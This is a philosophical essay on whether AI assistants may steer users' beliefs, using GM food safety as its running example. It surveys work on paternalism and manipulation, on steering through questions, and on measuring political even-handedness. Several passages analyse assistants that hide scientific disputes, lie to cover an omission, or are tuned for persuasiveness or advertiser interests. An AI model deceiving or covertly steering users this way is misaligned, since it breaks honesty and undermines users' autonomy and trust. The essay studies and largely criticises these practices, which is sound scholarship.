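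Lepoutre defines a falsehood as an inaccurate representation that someone knowingly chooses when a more accurate one is readily available. It can be a statement, a picture or an implication. He focuses on cases where the audience doesn't realise that the representation is inaccurate, because a lecturer who says "this is a gross simplification" isn't deceiving anybody. He thinks falsehoods can help people understand in three ways.

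The simplest method is to remove detail. For example, a series of maps could each show the whole Earth in a single colour that matches the average temperature at the time. The maps would be wrong about every region that was warmer or colder than average, but they would make the rise in the average easy to see.

Exaggeration makes a real feature more visible by enlarging it. Lepoutre's main example is *masking disagreement* on expert panels. Suppose eleven of twelve experts expect the sea to rise by about 50 centimetres and one expects 90. The twelfth agrees to keep quiet, and the panel announces that its position is "about 50 centimetres". The statement is true, since that is the panel's position, but the public will assume that all twelve agree. Lepoutre accepts that this is often deception, because the panel wants people to think there is less disagreement than there is. He defends it because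 many people treat any disagreement among scientists as a sign of bad science, and might wrongly dismiss the other eleven experts if they heard about the twelfth. John points out that dissenters often go along with the practice because they recognise that the shared claim meets a high standard of evidence, even though they disagree with it.

Finally, a falsehood can make something strange familiar, for example by turning it into a story with a hero and an obstacle. Metaphors work similarly. Comparing the atmosphere to a greenhouse helps people see how it traps heat, but hides the role of the oceans and makes warming seem faster than it is.

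The ozone "hole" combined all three. In 1985 scientists discovered that the ozone layer over Antarctica had become very thin, though ozone never disappears there completely. "Hole" became "decrease" in the title of an early paper after a referee objected. NASA's satellite image used a single colour for each wide range of measurements, which made a gradual thinning look like a gap with a sharp edge. Most people had no picture of stratospheric ozone, but they could easily imagine a hole in a shield. Lepoutre follows the historian Sebastian Grevsmuhl in thinking that the image was key to teaching the public about the danger. The case shows that an inaccurate picture can convey an important truth. It is weaker support for deception, since the image might have worked just as well with a caption explaining that the hole was a thin patch.

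### Lepoutre's conditions

Lepoutre doesn't think experts may mislead people whenever they expect good results. The justification depends on three conditions:

1. **The epistemic benefits outweigh the epistemic costs.** The falsehood must help people grasp something more significant than whatever it gets wrong. One guide to significance is how much a fact explains. The severe thinning of the ozone layer helps explain rising risks of skin cancer, whereas little depends on whether the thin area is literally a hole.
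2. **Honest methods would not do the job.** This is more likely when the subject is complex, the public knows little about it, the matter is urgent, and the media or other influential speakers are spreading confusion.
3. **The experts are not the only judges of whether the other conditions hold.** Lepoutre suggests panels with a range of values and perspectives, and an outside committee that compares a panel's public statements with its findings. The committee could consist of scientifically literate advisers or of randomly selected citizens with some training, and would blow the whistle on falsehoods that serve no proper purpose.

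He concedes that even a falsehood that meets these conditions takes away some of people's autonomy, because it bypasses their scrutiny of what they believe. But he thinks it can also increase their autonomy. People who learn that climate change is real can act on that knowledge according to their own values, whether that means using less energy or backing an engineering solution.

### Fauci's statements on masks

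The best-known recent example used against this kind of reasoning is what Anthony Fauci said about masks when he directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. According to Lepoutre, Fauci deliberately played down the effectiveness of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and later said this was partly to avoid a shortage among health workers. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk responded that scientists "should refrain from telling noble lies; all lies, really". She argues that people who discover they were deceived are likely to stop trusting the person who deceived them, and that scientists should be open about the limits of what they know.

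Lepoutre also has reservations about Fauci's statements, but for a different reason. They left someone who mainly wanted to avoid infection worse informed about how to do it, for the benefit of other people. An educational falsehood is supposed to leave its audience better able to pursue their own aims. He therefore thinks the case counts against misleading people to control their behaviour, but not necessarily against educational falsehoods.

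That distinction is sound in principle, but the public may have trouble applying it. They would see an expert who had said something misleading and then explained that it was for a good cause. Lepoutre acknowledges that hostile commentators could misrepresent the motive. He also argues that honesty has risks, because people who misunderstand scientific disagreement may lose trust when they hear about it. He points out that panels already mask disagreement and that trust in science remains fairly high, which he offers as tentative evidence that the danger of deception is limited. But this is weak evidence against Pamuk's worry, which is about what happens when people find out. We would expect trust to be high if most people had never heard of the practice.

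### Could an assistant meet the conditions?

D is close to masking disagreement, since it hides a real dispute to give the reader confidence in a well-supported claim. Lepoutre intends his defence to cover outright false assertions too, so it may also cover E. For GM food, it seems to cover neither.

Two of the circumstances that favour deception apply here: toxicology is complex, and many people know little about it. But someone who asks an assistant about GM food is rarely facing an emergency, and honest methods are available. A panel has little control over how newspapers describe its report, but an assistant can explain in the same answer why some scientists want stricter tests and why that hardly affects the case for foods already on sale. Answer B does this in two sentences. The case for masking disagreement would be stronger if the user had only minutes to decide on an urgent treatment,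 although they would then also have little chance to correct a mistake.

Whether the benefits of steering outweigh its harms depends on who is asking. The dispute over testing is a minor detail to a user who only wants to know whether their breakfast cereal is safe, but it may be the most important fact in the answer for someone whose company wants to sell a new GM crop. An assistant that knows nothing about the user has to guess what they need, as a scientific panel does when it writes for a mixed audience.

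Accountability is difficult but possible. An outside committee could read the developer's instructions and inspect a sample of answers, much as Lepoutre's committee would examine a panel's reports. It would have to work partly in secret, because publishing a policy of overstating agreement on certain topics would alert users to the overstatement.

Assistants face follow-up questions that panels mostly avoid. After reading D, a user can ask, "Do any scientists disagree?" The assistant must then either reveal the dispute, which undoes the masking and may damage the user's trust, or deny it, which turns D into E. A panel's report can leave the question unanswered, but an assistant that refuses to answer gives the user reason to be suspicious. The assistant may therefore have to lie to maintain an omission that looks minor in a single answer.

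### Correcting one belief and distorting another

Withholding evidence can go wrong even when nobody finds out. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that it can produce *epistemic spillovers*, unintended effects on a person's other beliefs. These occur because one piece of evidence can bear on several questions, in ways that depend on what else the person knows.

Joshi illustrates this with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, and wants to convince Peacock. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett left the house that evening, because he expects her to give it too much weight. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But unlike Mustard, she knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has large gambling debts. If Mustard had told her when Scarlett left, she would have realised that Scarlett was Wadsworth's accomplice in an insurance fraud.

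The same thing could happen with answer D. Suppose a user is 90% confident that GM foods on sale are safe, and thinks it equally likely that the tests for new GM products are too weak or strong enough. The user has not yet heard that some scientists want stricter tests. Suppose also that scientists would be 1.2 times as likely to make this demand if the foods on sale were unsafe, and three times as likely to make it if the tests were too weak. These numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence would work:

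| | Before the news | After weighing it correctly | If the answer omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods on sale are safe | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Tests for new products are too weak | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The developer worries that users will overreact to the news and become only 70% confident that the foods are safe, so it trains the assistant to leave the news out. This works for the question about food on sale, because the user ends up two percentage points too confident when they might have been 18 points too doubtful. But their belief about the tests is 25 points lower than the evidence supports. If they are about to vote on rules for testing, the answer has probably done more harm than good.

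One reply is that spillovers can be beneficial too. Someone who never hears about the dispute over GM testing may also avoid an unjustified worry about vaccines. Joshi answers that people are usually fairly good at seeing what new evidence supports, so withholding evidence will tend to do harm. He allows exceptions where the question is narrow. For a jury, reaching the right verdict matters much more than having an accurate view of the defendant's character.

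Another reply is specific to assistants. Joshi argues that experts can't foresee spillovers well because each knows only a small field, while practical questions cross many. A language model trained on texts from many fields may predict more of these spillovers. But it would also need information about what the user already believes. Mustard's mistake, for example, was about what Peacock knew, not about the murder.

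The objection applies more to omitting evidence than to emphasizing some of it. Joshi doesn't count an ordinary summary as interference if the rest of the evidence is reasonably accessible, though he is unsure what to say about a finding that appears only in a late footnote. C is a similar borderline case. Joshi also prefers the gentler method of telling people about the misleading evidence and explaining that the experts have already taken it into account. An assistant could do that in a sentence, provided the experts have in fact taken it into account.

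### Whose good does the steering serve?

Emma Bullock doubts that any distinctively epistemic kind of paternalism is defensible. Her argument is a dilemma about why true beliefs matter.

If true beliefs matter because they contribute to a person's well-being, then well-being should take priority whenever the two conflict, and false beliefs will sometimes be better. Pang reports Bullock's examples, which include drug campaigns that exaggerate the dangers, placebos that patients take for real medicine, and therapies that give people an inflated view of themselves. Anyone who approves of these is an ordinary paternalist who promotes true beliefs when they help people. This would be alarming in an AI assistant, because the reasoning that supports leading with the consensus on GM food would also support misleading a user whenever a falsehood would do them more good.

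Bullock argues that even if true beliefs are worth promoting for their own sake, they are not valuable enough to justify overriding a person's control over their own life. Jackson agrees with her that if someone secretly played physics lectures to a sleeping friend, the friend would have a right to complain, even if they had wanted to learn quantum mechanics and woke up understanding it.

Pang replies that Bullock treats knowledge as only a means to a good life, but that being able to understand the world and contribute to what others know is part of living well. A defender of epistemic paternalism can therefore care about well-being and still have a special reason to promote knowledge. Pang also argues that true beliefs are not the only epistemic good, since people need relevant information and can have too much of it. These arguments weaken the dilemma but leave open how much interference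 the value of knowledge can justify.

A better reply for assistants may be that the sleeping friend didn't ask anything, whereas a user who types a question about GM food wants to know the answer. Putting the best-supported view first gives the user more of what they came for and takes away very little control. This reply supports B and perhaps C. It is less convincing for D, because a user who asks whether a food is safe has not asked the assistant to hide disagreements that might matter to them.

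Some steering is meant to benefit other people rather than the user, as when an assistant presses the case for vaccination in order to protect others. Protecting others may be a good reason to steer, but it needs its own defence. It also raises Lepoutre's complaint about Fauci's statements, that they used some people to benefit others.

### Asking the user first

Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that controlling evidence works in trials, where everybody knows what the question is. In most inquiries, the question is less fixed. He imagines a library visitor who overhears a woman looking for books on the Vietnam War, spots an unreliable one on the shelf and hides it until she has gone. This could deprive her of a useful book, even though it looks like a favour. While reading about the war, she might become interested in war photography,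 or in the battles her father fought in, and the hidden book might have been a good introduction to one of those.

Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both hold that a true belief benefits a person only to the extent that they are interested in the question it answers. Simpson uses this premise against them, arguing that people's interests change as they learn, so a helper who doesn't consult them will often fail to notice what would now help. People also have limited time and attention. Even if everyone had reason to learn something about COVID-19, learning more about it may not always have been a better use of someone's time than seeing friends or thinking over what they already knew. If the library visitor had asked the woman what she wanted to find out, he could have warned her about the book and let her decide. Simpson would call that collaboration, because the visitor would have consulted her.

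Unlike a broadcaster, an assistant can ask each person what they want to know. When a user asks whether GM food is safe, it could reply, "Are you asking about the health risks of food on sale, about new products, or about the environment?" If the user answers "food on sale", an answer that concentrates on the National Academies' review reflects the user's choice and needs much less justification. Because asking is so easy, it is also harder to excuse withholding something based on a guess about what the user needs.

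Asking slows the user down, and the options in the question can steer them as much as an answer would. Ahlstrom-Vij's worry also applies, because an overconfident user may decline the information they need. It makes sense to ask when the user's reply would substantially change the answer, and otherwise to give something like B, which is short and states the limits of its main claim.

Unrequested corrections are a harder case. Suppose a user wants a recipe without GM ingredients "because they cause cancer". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how far assistants support users' agency, counts unrequested correction of misinformation as a form of support. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) acknowledges that this practice is in tension with the wish to avoid paternalism. The tension is real, but much depends on how the assistant makes the correction. If it supplies the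 recipe and adds a sentence about the evidence, the user can question or ignore that sentence. If it quietly includes GM ingredients, or lectures the user before giving the recipe, it puts its own purpose ahead of the user's.

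## The view that steering is manipulation

Suppose a developer drafts forty answers about GM food, tests them on users, and keeps the one that leads the fewest people to ask another question. Every sentence in that answer is true, and its readers end up believing what most scientists believe. A reader who learned how the developer had chosen the answer might still feel used. Someone who defends steering as paternalism would ask whether the answer left readers better informed, but people who call steering manipulation object to how the answer changed readers' minds, whatever those readers now believe.

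This objection applies even if an assistant says only true things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that even a nudge that only provides information might manipulate through the choice of information. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. Manipulation can be justified on balance, as when someone tricks a drunk friend out of driving home. But if steering is manipulation, it needs a justification of that kind even when the view it promotes is true.

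### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what the examples have in common. Four accounts differ on which of three answers are manipulative: B, which reports the dispute over testing; C, which plays it down; and D, which leaves it out and calls the question settled.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. None of the three answers does this. A reader of D who concludes that GM food is safe has reasoned sensibly from the word "settled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the account as too narrow, because people commonly call guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, though neither bypasses deliberation. A supporter of the account could still condemn D as deception.

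Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. B's influence isn't hidden, because its opening words explain why the majority view comes first. C's influence is partly hidden. Users can see that the critics get one sentence, but they can't see that some of the critics are scientists. D probably counts as manipulation, because a user could discover the omission only by asking a follow-up question, and nothing in the answer prompts one.

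This account does not easily cover open manipulation, such as a guilt trip, which the target usually notices. Radim Belohrad has suggested that only the manipulator's intention needs to be hidden. That change would matter for assistants, because users can see how an answer is ordered but rarely know what the developer wanted that order to achieve.

According to Robert Noggle, a person manipulates by trickery when they try to make someone believe, want, feel or attend to something in a way that they themselves regard as mistaken. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he tries to explain manipulative pressure and trickery together. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's approach as centred on the influencer, so two writers could produce C word for word and only one of them be manipulating. Giving the critics one short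 sentence is honest if the writer thinks that is all they deserve, but it is a trick if the writer thinks they deserve a paragraph and cuts it to keep readers from worrying. Even B would be a trick if its writer privately thought GM food was dangerous.

It is unclear whose opinion counts when a language model writes the answer. The developer may have an opinion about leading with the scientific consensus but no opinion about the last sentence of C.

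In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk accepts that trickery explains many standard cases but argues that the trickery account "fails where it matters most". He proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants to change what someone thinks or does, and chooses the means without caring whether they reveal reasons to that person. The developer with forty drafts fits this description, even if the winning draft is B and nobody wanted readers to make a mistake.

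| Account | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Partly | Probably |
| Trickery | Only if the writer thinks the emphasis misleading | Only if the writer thinks the critics deserve more attention | Yes, if the writer knows the dispute matters |
| Carelessness | Only if the writer didn't care about showing reasons | Depends on why the writer chose the wording | Almost certainly |

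An outsider can look for bypassed reasoning or hidden influence by studying an answer and its readers. Trickery and carelessness depend on how the answer was produced, which perhaps only the developer knows. Klenk's account suits assistants best, because it can apply to a developer who has no opinion about individual sentences. But it has the awkward implication that if B was chosen as the most persuasive answer, it was manipulative because the developer was careless, even though readers received the reasons and lost very little.

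### What the user loses

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) tries to explain why even a helpful nudge can seem disrespectful. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's own decisions, and *non-alienation* is living by one's own deep commitments. A committed dieter who gives in to a dessert has had the final say but has acted against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the son protects those commitments by overriding his father's decision.

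The best nudges violate neither value. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist, so the owner of his cafeteria places it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, and when he doesn't, he acts as he thinks he should.

To explain what is missing, Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The shot would be a full achievement only if the archer hit the bullseye *because* of his skill. Similarly, people are fully autonomous only if they live by their commitments because they decided to. In the cafeteria, Enoch left the bacon partly because of what the owner did.

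A user who reads B or C still decides what to believe. Most users presumably want true beliefs about their food, so an answer that is right about the foods on sale also serves their commitments. B and C differ in what explains the user's belief. Enoch says that telling a kosher diner which dish contains bacon doesn't threaten the diner's autonomy, because the choice is explained by the information and not by how it was delivered. B is similar, since the scientific agreement it reports can explain why its readers believe the foods on sale are safe. A full explanation of what C's readers believe may also have to include the layout. D does more harm, because misleading people about a decision is one of the standard ways to compromise their autonomy.

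Enoch thinks autonomy comes in degrees, which helps with mixed cases like C. He describes an employer who gives her staff good reasons to save for retirement, in a deep voice that she knows will make them trust her. She persuades and nudges them at the same time. Enoch also thinks intention matters. If the cafeteria owner had put the bacon out of sight for no particular reason, Enoch would usually see no significant loss of autonomy, although the effect on diners would be the same.

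Enoch holds that every nudge falls short of the ideal, but that a nudge is wrong only when the people involved owe each other something better. So we can't use his view to decide whether C wrongs its readers until we know what an assistant owes its users.

His argument is also about choices more than beliefs. In a companion draft, *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, Enoch writes that what matters to him about a retirement plan is choosing the right one, so leaving the decision to someone else may be an exercise of his autonomy. Someone who only wants to know whether their breakfast cereal is safe could say the same, but it is less clear that a voter deciding on rules for GM crops could.

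### Relying on good reasoning for one's own ends

Levy defends nudges by arguing that people who respond to them are reasoning. Parmer agrees that they can be reasoning well, but thinks this makes a different kind of manipulation possible. He imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and less profitable ones, which cost about the same but are tastier or healthier, by the tills. Many shoppers follow a sensible rule and take the first snack that is good enough. They leave with the worse snack, and the grocer's profit was no reason for them to choose it.

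The grocer's plan depends on shoppers' reasoning rather than bypassing it, and works best on those who see no reason to keep looking. Parmer concludes that the grocer manipulates them, and that accounts based on bypassing or impeding reason can't explain why. Parmer objects to the control the grocer gains by using other people's good judgment for his own ends.

Readers follow a similar rule when they stop at the first adequate answer. A developer that sold advertising to seed companies could put the National Academies' finding at the top and the dispute over testing far below it. Readers who stopped early would sensibly reach a true belief about the foods on sale, but they would miss the dispute, as the advertisers wanted.

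This objection is stronger against steering for profit than against steering in general. A developer that aims only to inform its users is not using their reasoning against their interests. But Parmer's argument means that a developer can't rule out manipulation just by showing that its users reason well about what they read.

### The publicity test

Shoppers who knew about the grocer's plan might walk on to the tills. This suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the influence would still work if the influencer disclosed it. Sunstein similarly holds that officials who nudge owe citizens transparency.

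We can apply the test to the five answers by imagining that each comes with an honest note about how it was written. A's note would read, "I gave both sides equal space, although far more scientists accept that these foods are safe." That would destroy the impression of an even split, so A fails even though it looks the most neutral. B passes easily because readers can already see from the answer that most scientists hold its opening view.

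The note for C would read, "I named only supporters and said little about the critics so that you would feel confident." The survey and the National Academies' review would still be some evidence, but the list of supporters would be much less persuasive. The writer of D couldn't disclose the omission without undoing it, and E works only on people who don't know it is a lie.

The test is useful but has several gaps:

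- An influence may survive because people can't resist it. A reader may know that C is one-sided and still be unable to judge how far to correct for it.
- Open influence can be wrong. Someone who nags or threatens to sulk hides nothing.
- Honest influence can fail. A reader who distrusts technology companies might reject B on learning that company policy was to lead with the scientific consensus, although B gave good evidence.
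- The result depends on what the note says. "We put well-supported views first" sounds harmless, whereas "we kept the draft that ended the most conversations" does not, and both could describe the same answer.

Enoch adds that disclosing a nudge reduces the loss of autonomy but doesn't eliminate it. He imagines a cafeteria with a sign that tells customers the salads are at eye level and the fries are just below. A diner's decision to go in helps explain why they eat salad, but they would be more autonomous if they chose salad for its merits, without a nudge. Experiments are needed to measure how much a notice changes what readers believe.

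### Steering at the scale of AI

Disclosure is less useful when people are each influenced differently. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that if one person sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to draw on when criticising the policy. If assistants steered every user differently, the only thing everyone saw might be a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

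Koralus's larger concern is how societies discover their mistakes. In science and markets, many people try things, compare results and adjust, and nobody controls the outcome. He calls this decentralised adaptive learning, and values the process more than any conclusion it has produced so far, because circumstances change.

Koralus gives the example of pensions. Workers could sensibly ignore the subject when employers guaranteed their pensions, but that habit hurt them once they had to plan for themselves. A default savings plan may suit workers today and leave them unprepared for the next change. He fears that assistants could leave people similarly unprepared across most of life. If an assistant's view of the world rules out certain options in advance, people get fewer chances to consider them and discover that the assistant was wrong. Outsiders can also exploit a single set of criteria,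 and some agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

Koralus's argument counts against D more than B. The scientific consensus on GM food came from decentralised inquiry, and an assistant that reports it with its limits passes on what that inquiry found. D hides an open question that users might otherwise have raised with regulators or researchers.

Koralus wants assistants to help people examine their own views by asking questions, as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure a student considers the main positions and objections, but doesn't try to convert the student. The student may not be able to tell what the tutor thinks.

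Suppose a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor asks about someone who looks at a broken watch that shows noon when it happens to be noon. Most people decide that this person doesn't know the time, so the student will probably revise the definition. Koralus thinks the change of mind is the student's own, even though the tutor asked the question. He calls the goal *erotetic equilibrium*, a state in which a person's judgment would stay the same if they considered further relevant questions.

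An assistant could ask a user who thinks GM food is safe, "Would it matter to you if the evidence covered only foods already on sale?" A user who said yes would have found the limit that D hides. Such questions would annoy someone who wanted a quick answer about cereal, and Koralus accepts that people can't examine everything.

### Questions steer too

An assistant can also steer by choosing what to ask. Koralus concedes that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher". He imagines using an app to order food in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, but the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and a fear of missing out leads him to order something he wouldn't choose on reflection. He answers that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, but users can't easily check whether it is.

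In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) use a mathematical model, rather than an experiment, to work out how far an assistant could steer someone with questions alone. In the basic model, an assistant helps a user choose one item from a set, but prefers some items for reasons of its own. Each question divides the remaining items into groups. The user learns the average value of each group, picks the group with the highest average, and continues until one item is left. The assistant can't lie or remove anything from the set.

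Suppose four restaurants are worth 10, 6, 4 and 0 to a user who doesn't know this, and the assistant's owner earns most from the one worth 6. The assistant asks, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other three average about 4.7, so the user takes the restaurant worth 6 and never discovers the one worth 10. An assistant that knew what each item was worth to the user could lead them to any item worth at least the average of the whole set, which is 5 here. By the model's standard, the user has nothing to regret, because no group they turned down had a higher average.

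An assistant that doesn't know the user's values has much less power. If it always makes its recommendations in the same order, it may secure only a tiny fraction of what a fully informed assistant could. If it randomises its recommendations in the best way, it can expect at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what the informed assistant could secure, where *n* is the number of items. With four restaurants, that is at least a third. This suggests that an assistant with a long record of someone's conversations could steer them more effectively than one they have just started using. Banchio and colleagues note that an assistant might have good aims, such as showing people a balanced range of sources.

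The model concerns choices between items, so it doesn't measure how questions change beliefs. But in an article for Bocconi University, Banchio applies the idea to current events, where an assistant that selects and orders sources shapes how people form opinions. An assistant might ask a worried user, "Is your concern about GM food mainly your health or the environment?" The user picks health, gets an excellent answer about it, and may never mention corporate control of seeds, which might have mattered to them more.

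So replacing answers with questions would not end steering. It might be better to give a short general answer first and ask questions afterwards. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, recommends something similar for politics, with users starting from a fairly generic answer and the conversation developing from there (Fortune, 2025). If everyone saw roughly the same opening, they could also discuss and criticise it, which would meet part of Koralus's objection to personalisation.

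Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes measuring whether the influence is acceptable by checking whether an assistant changes a user's views in roughly the way a *deliberative poll* would. In these polls, randomly selected citizens with different views discuss policy questions, and researchers survey them before and after. The test could apply to the assistant's questions as well as its answers. But it measures how views change and not what caused the change, so an assistant could pass by tricking users into the right shift.

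### The comparison with teachers and editors

The strongest reply from defenders of steering is that if C manipulates, so does every good teacher and editor. A biology teacher with one lesson on GM crops explains the main findings, briefly mentions the objections at the end and leaves out the rest. An editor decides which expert appears in the first paragraph and which quotation to cut. Both hope to leave people with true beliefs, and we usually think they are doing their jobs well.

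Some emphasis is inevitable, but that isn't enough to justify a particular choice of emphasis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded subway train with a rival for a job. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle him to bump his rival out of the door to make him late for the interview. A teacher can better defend emphasis on the grounds that students came to learn and it helps them do so.

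Enoch can accept much of this. His examples are a lecturer who is amusing so that students respond better to the material, and a department that wins over its dean with an attractive presentation. Both involve some loss of autonomy, but Enoch finds it hard to imagine human life without them. If C is no worse than these, "manipulation" is too strong a word for it.

But good teachers also try to prepare their students to judge the next case themselves, and the whole class hears the same lesson and can ask questions about it. Parents and colleagues can read the textbook. A newspaper's readers can compare it with a rival paper and write in to complain. These checks are part of the reason we let teachers and editors choose what to emphasise.

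The comparison protects C if the critics got one sentence because the writer honestly thought they needed no more. It doesn't protect a C that won a contest for the most persuasive wording, because a teacher who chose examples that way would also be careless in Klenk's sense. It doesn't protect D either, because a teacher who knew about a relevant scientific dispute and told the class the question was settled would deserve criticism too.

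### Scale, personalisation and trust

Scale alone doesn't make an assistant different in kind from a teacher. A national curriculum also reaches millions of people, and a mistake in it does widespread harm without wronging any one pupil more than one teacher's mistake would. But scale lets a developer test its influence much more thoroughly than a teacher can, by comparing wordings across millions of conversations and keeping whatever works. Its influence can then become careless even if nobody planned to mislead people.

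Personalisation comes closer to a difference in kind. Private tutors and doctors also adapt what they say, but each deals with a limited number of people and is personally answerable for the advice. An assistant might mention the dispute over GM testing only to users who already support the technology, because it predicts that the others would overreact. Each answer might look reasonable by itself, but the pattern across users would be unfair. No user could see that pattern, and there would be no shared audience, such as a class or a newspaper's readership, to notice it.

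Trust affects what the developer owes the user. People expect a seed company's website to favour GM food, so C would wrong them less there than in an assistant whose developer advertises it as impartial. People who trust an assistant are also less likely to check its answers, which makes its influence harder to notice. But this is also true of patients who trust their doctor, and people usually conclude that doctors must be more careful, not that they should stop giving advice.

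None of this makes B manipulative, because B includes the reasons for favouring one view and the limits of the evidence. The charge of manipulation is much stronger against a developer that tests wordings for persuasiveness, tailors them to each user and tells users that the result is impartial. The developer could do this even with an answer as mild as C, and users could not tell from the text.

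## The view that assistants should lay out the positions and not steer

A developer who wants to avoid manipulating users could have the assistant lay out the main positions, with the support for each, and leave the user to decide. Supporters of this approach want assistants to be *even-handed*, which means applying the same standards of help, tone and scrutiny to opposed positions. People often take even-handedness to mean giving each position equal space, and the main objection to even-handedness is that it leads to false balance, as in answer A.

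### Why assistants might need to be even-handed

Many contested questions depend on values as well as facts. Economists can estimate how much money a higher tax on the wealthy would raise, but they have no special authority on how much equality is worth compared with growth. An assistant that steers users toward one answer makes that value judgment for them, even if its economics is sound.

The same assistant also serves people who disagree with one another. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that no designer could work out the right moral position on every issue in every country. His example is Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. According to research by Emillie de Keulenaar, a language model assigns the region to a different country depending on whether the user asks in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Giving everyone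 the same answer seems obviously right, but it requires someone to choose that answer.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Another argument concerns trust. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw their account of neutrality from conflict mediation, where a mediator stays neutral so that both sides will keep trusting the process. Similarly, Stray and colleagues would rather have one source of information that all opponents trust than a separate trusted source for each side, because people who share no source find it harder to resolve anything else. They think society needs some neutral assistants, but not that every assistant must be neutral.

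This view allows an assistant to change people's beliefs. Stray points out that if a developer measured how conversations affect people's votes and trained the effect away, the assistant would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop users from changing their minds. He thinks that if one side has better evidence, that evidence should persuade people. He objects to persuasion that works by leaving out important facts or perspectives.

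### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes a way to measure whether an answer is fair. Researchers show the answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they wanted. The best answer is the one that all sides approve at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval*. He modelled it on Wikipedia's policy that editors should describe a dispute in a way that all the major participants can accept.

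Suppose a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, and the developer has two draft answers. Among supporters of higher taxes, 80% say the first draft represents their side fairly, but only 40% of opponents say the same of theirs. For the second draft, the figure is 60% on each side. If the sides are equally large, each draft has 60% approval overall. Under Stray's rule, the developer would choose the second. The choice would be the same if supporters made up 90% of the population, even though overall approval would then be 76% for the first draft and 60% for the second. The rule gives each side the same weight whatever its size, which protects small groups.

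Equal approval alone is a poor goal, because an answer that only 20% of each side approved would meet it. In their formal definition, Stray and colleagues therefore discard any draft if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining drafts form the *Pareto frontier*. The best answer is the draft on the frontier with the smallest approval gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval of the draft.

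Now suppose the developer writes a third draft, which 70% of supporters and 64% of opponents approve. Both sides approve it at a higher rate than the 60–60 draft, so the 60–60 draft is eliminated. The third draft then beats the 80–40 draft because its gap is 6 points rather than 40. This way, nobody has to accept a worse answer just to make the approval rates equal.

A developer could measure balance in other ways, such as by maximising the approval of the less satisfied side. In theory the choice doesn't matter if tiny changes in wording can trade one side's approval for the other's, because the frontier then crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point, which is the best point on each of these measures. With only a few drafts, the best draft can depend on the measure. Between a 90–55 draft and a 54–60 draft, the second has the smaller gap, but the less satisfied side does slightly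 better under the first. Stray and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference to their results.

### Can opponents approve of the same answer?

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and asked them about 20 policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They based their prompts on real Reddit posts, some neutral and others strongly partisan. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs.

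Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one answer and rated how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), on which 0.75 means agreement. The statement is broader than the question Stray first proposed, but ratings of fairness and inclusion followed much the same pattern.

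| Type of answer | Average approval, more conservative side | Average approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Among the answers tested, the balanced one achieved maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. People approved of it only a little less than of an answer written for their own side, so a developer might not lose many users by being even-handed.

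Approval fell more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The balanced answers always gave each side one paragraph, so the researchers attribute these falls to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant complained that there were not two sides to school vouchers, because people who supported them were wrong.

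This is good evidence that an answer can satisfy people who disagree about values. But the researchers measured approval rather than what people learned, and they deliberately left out purely factual disputes such as whether the climate is changing.

### Approximating neutrality

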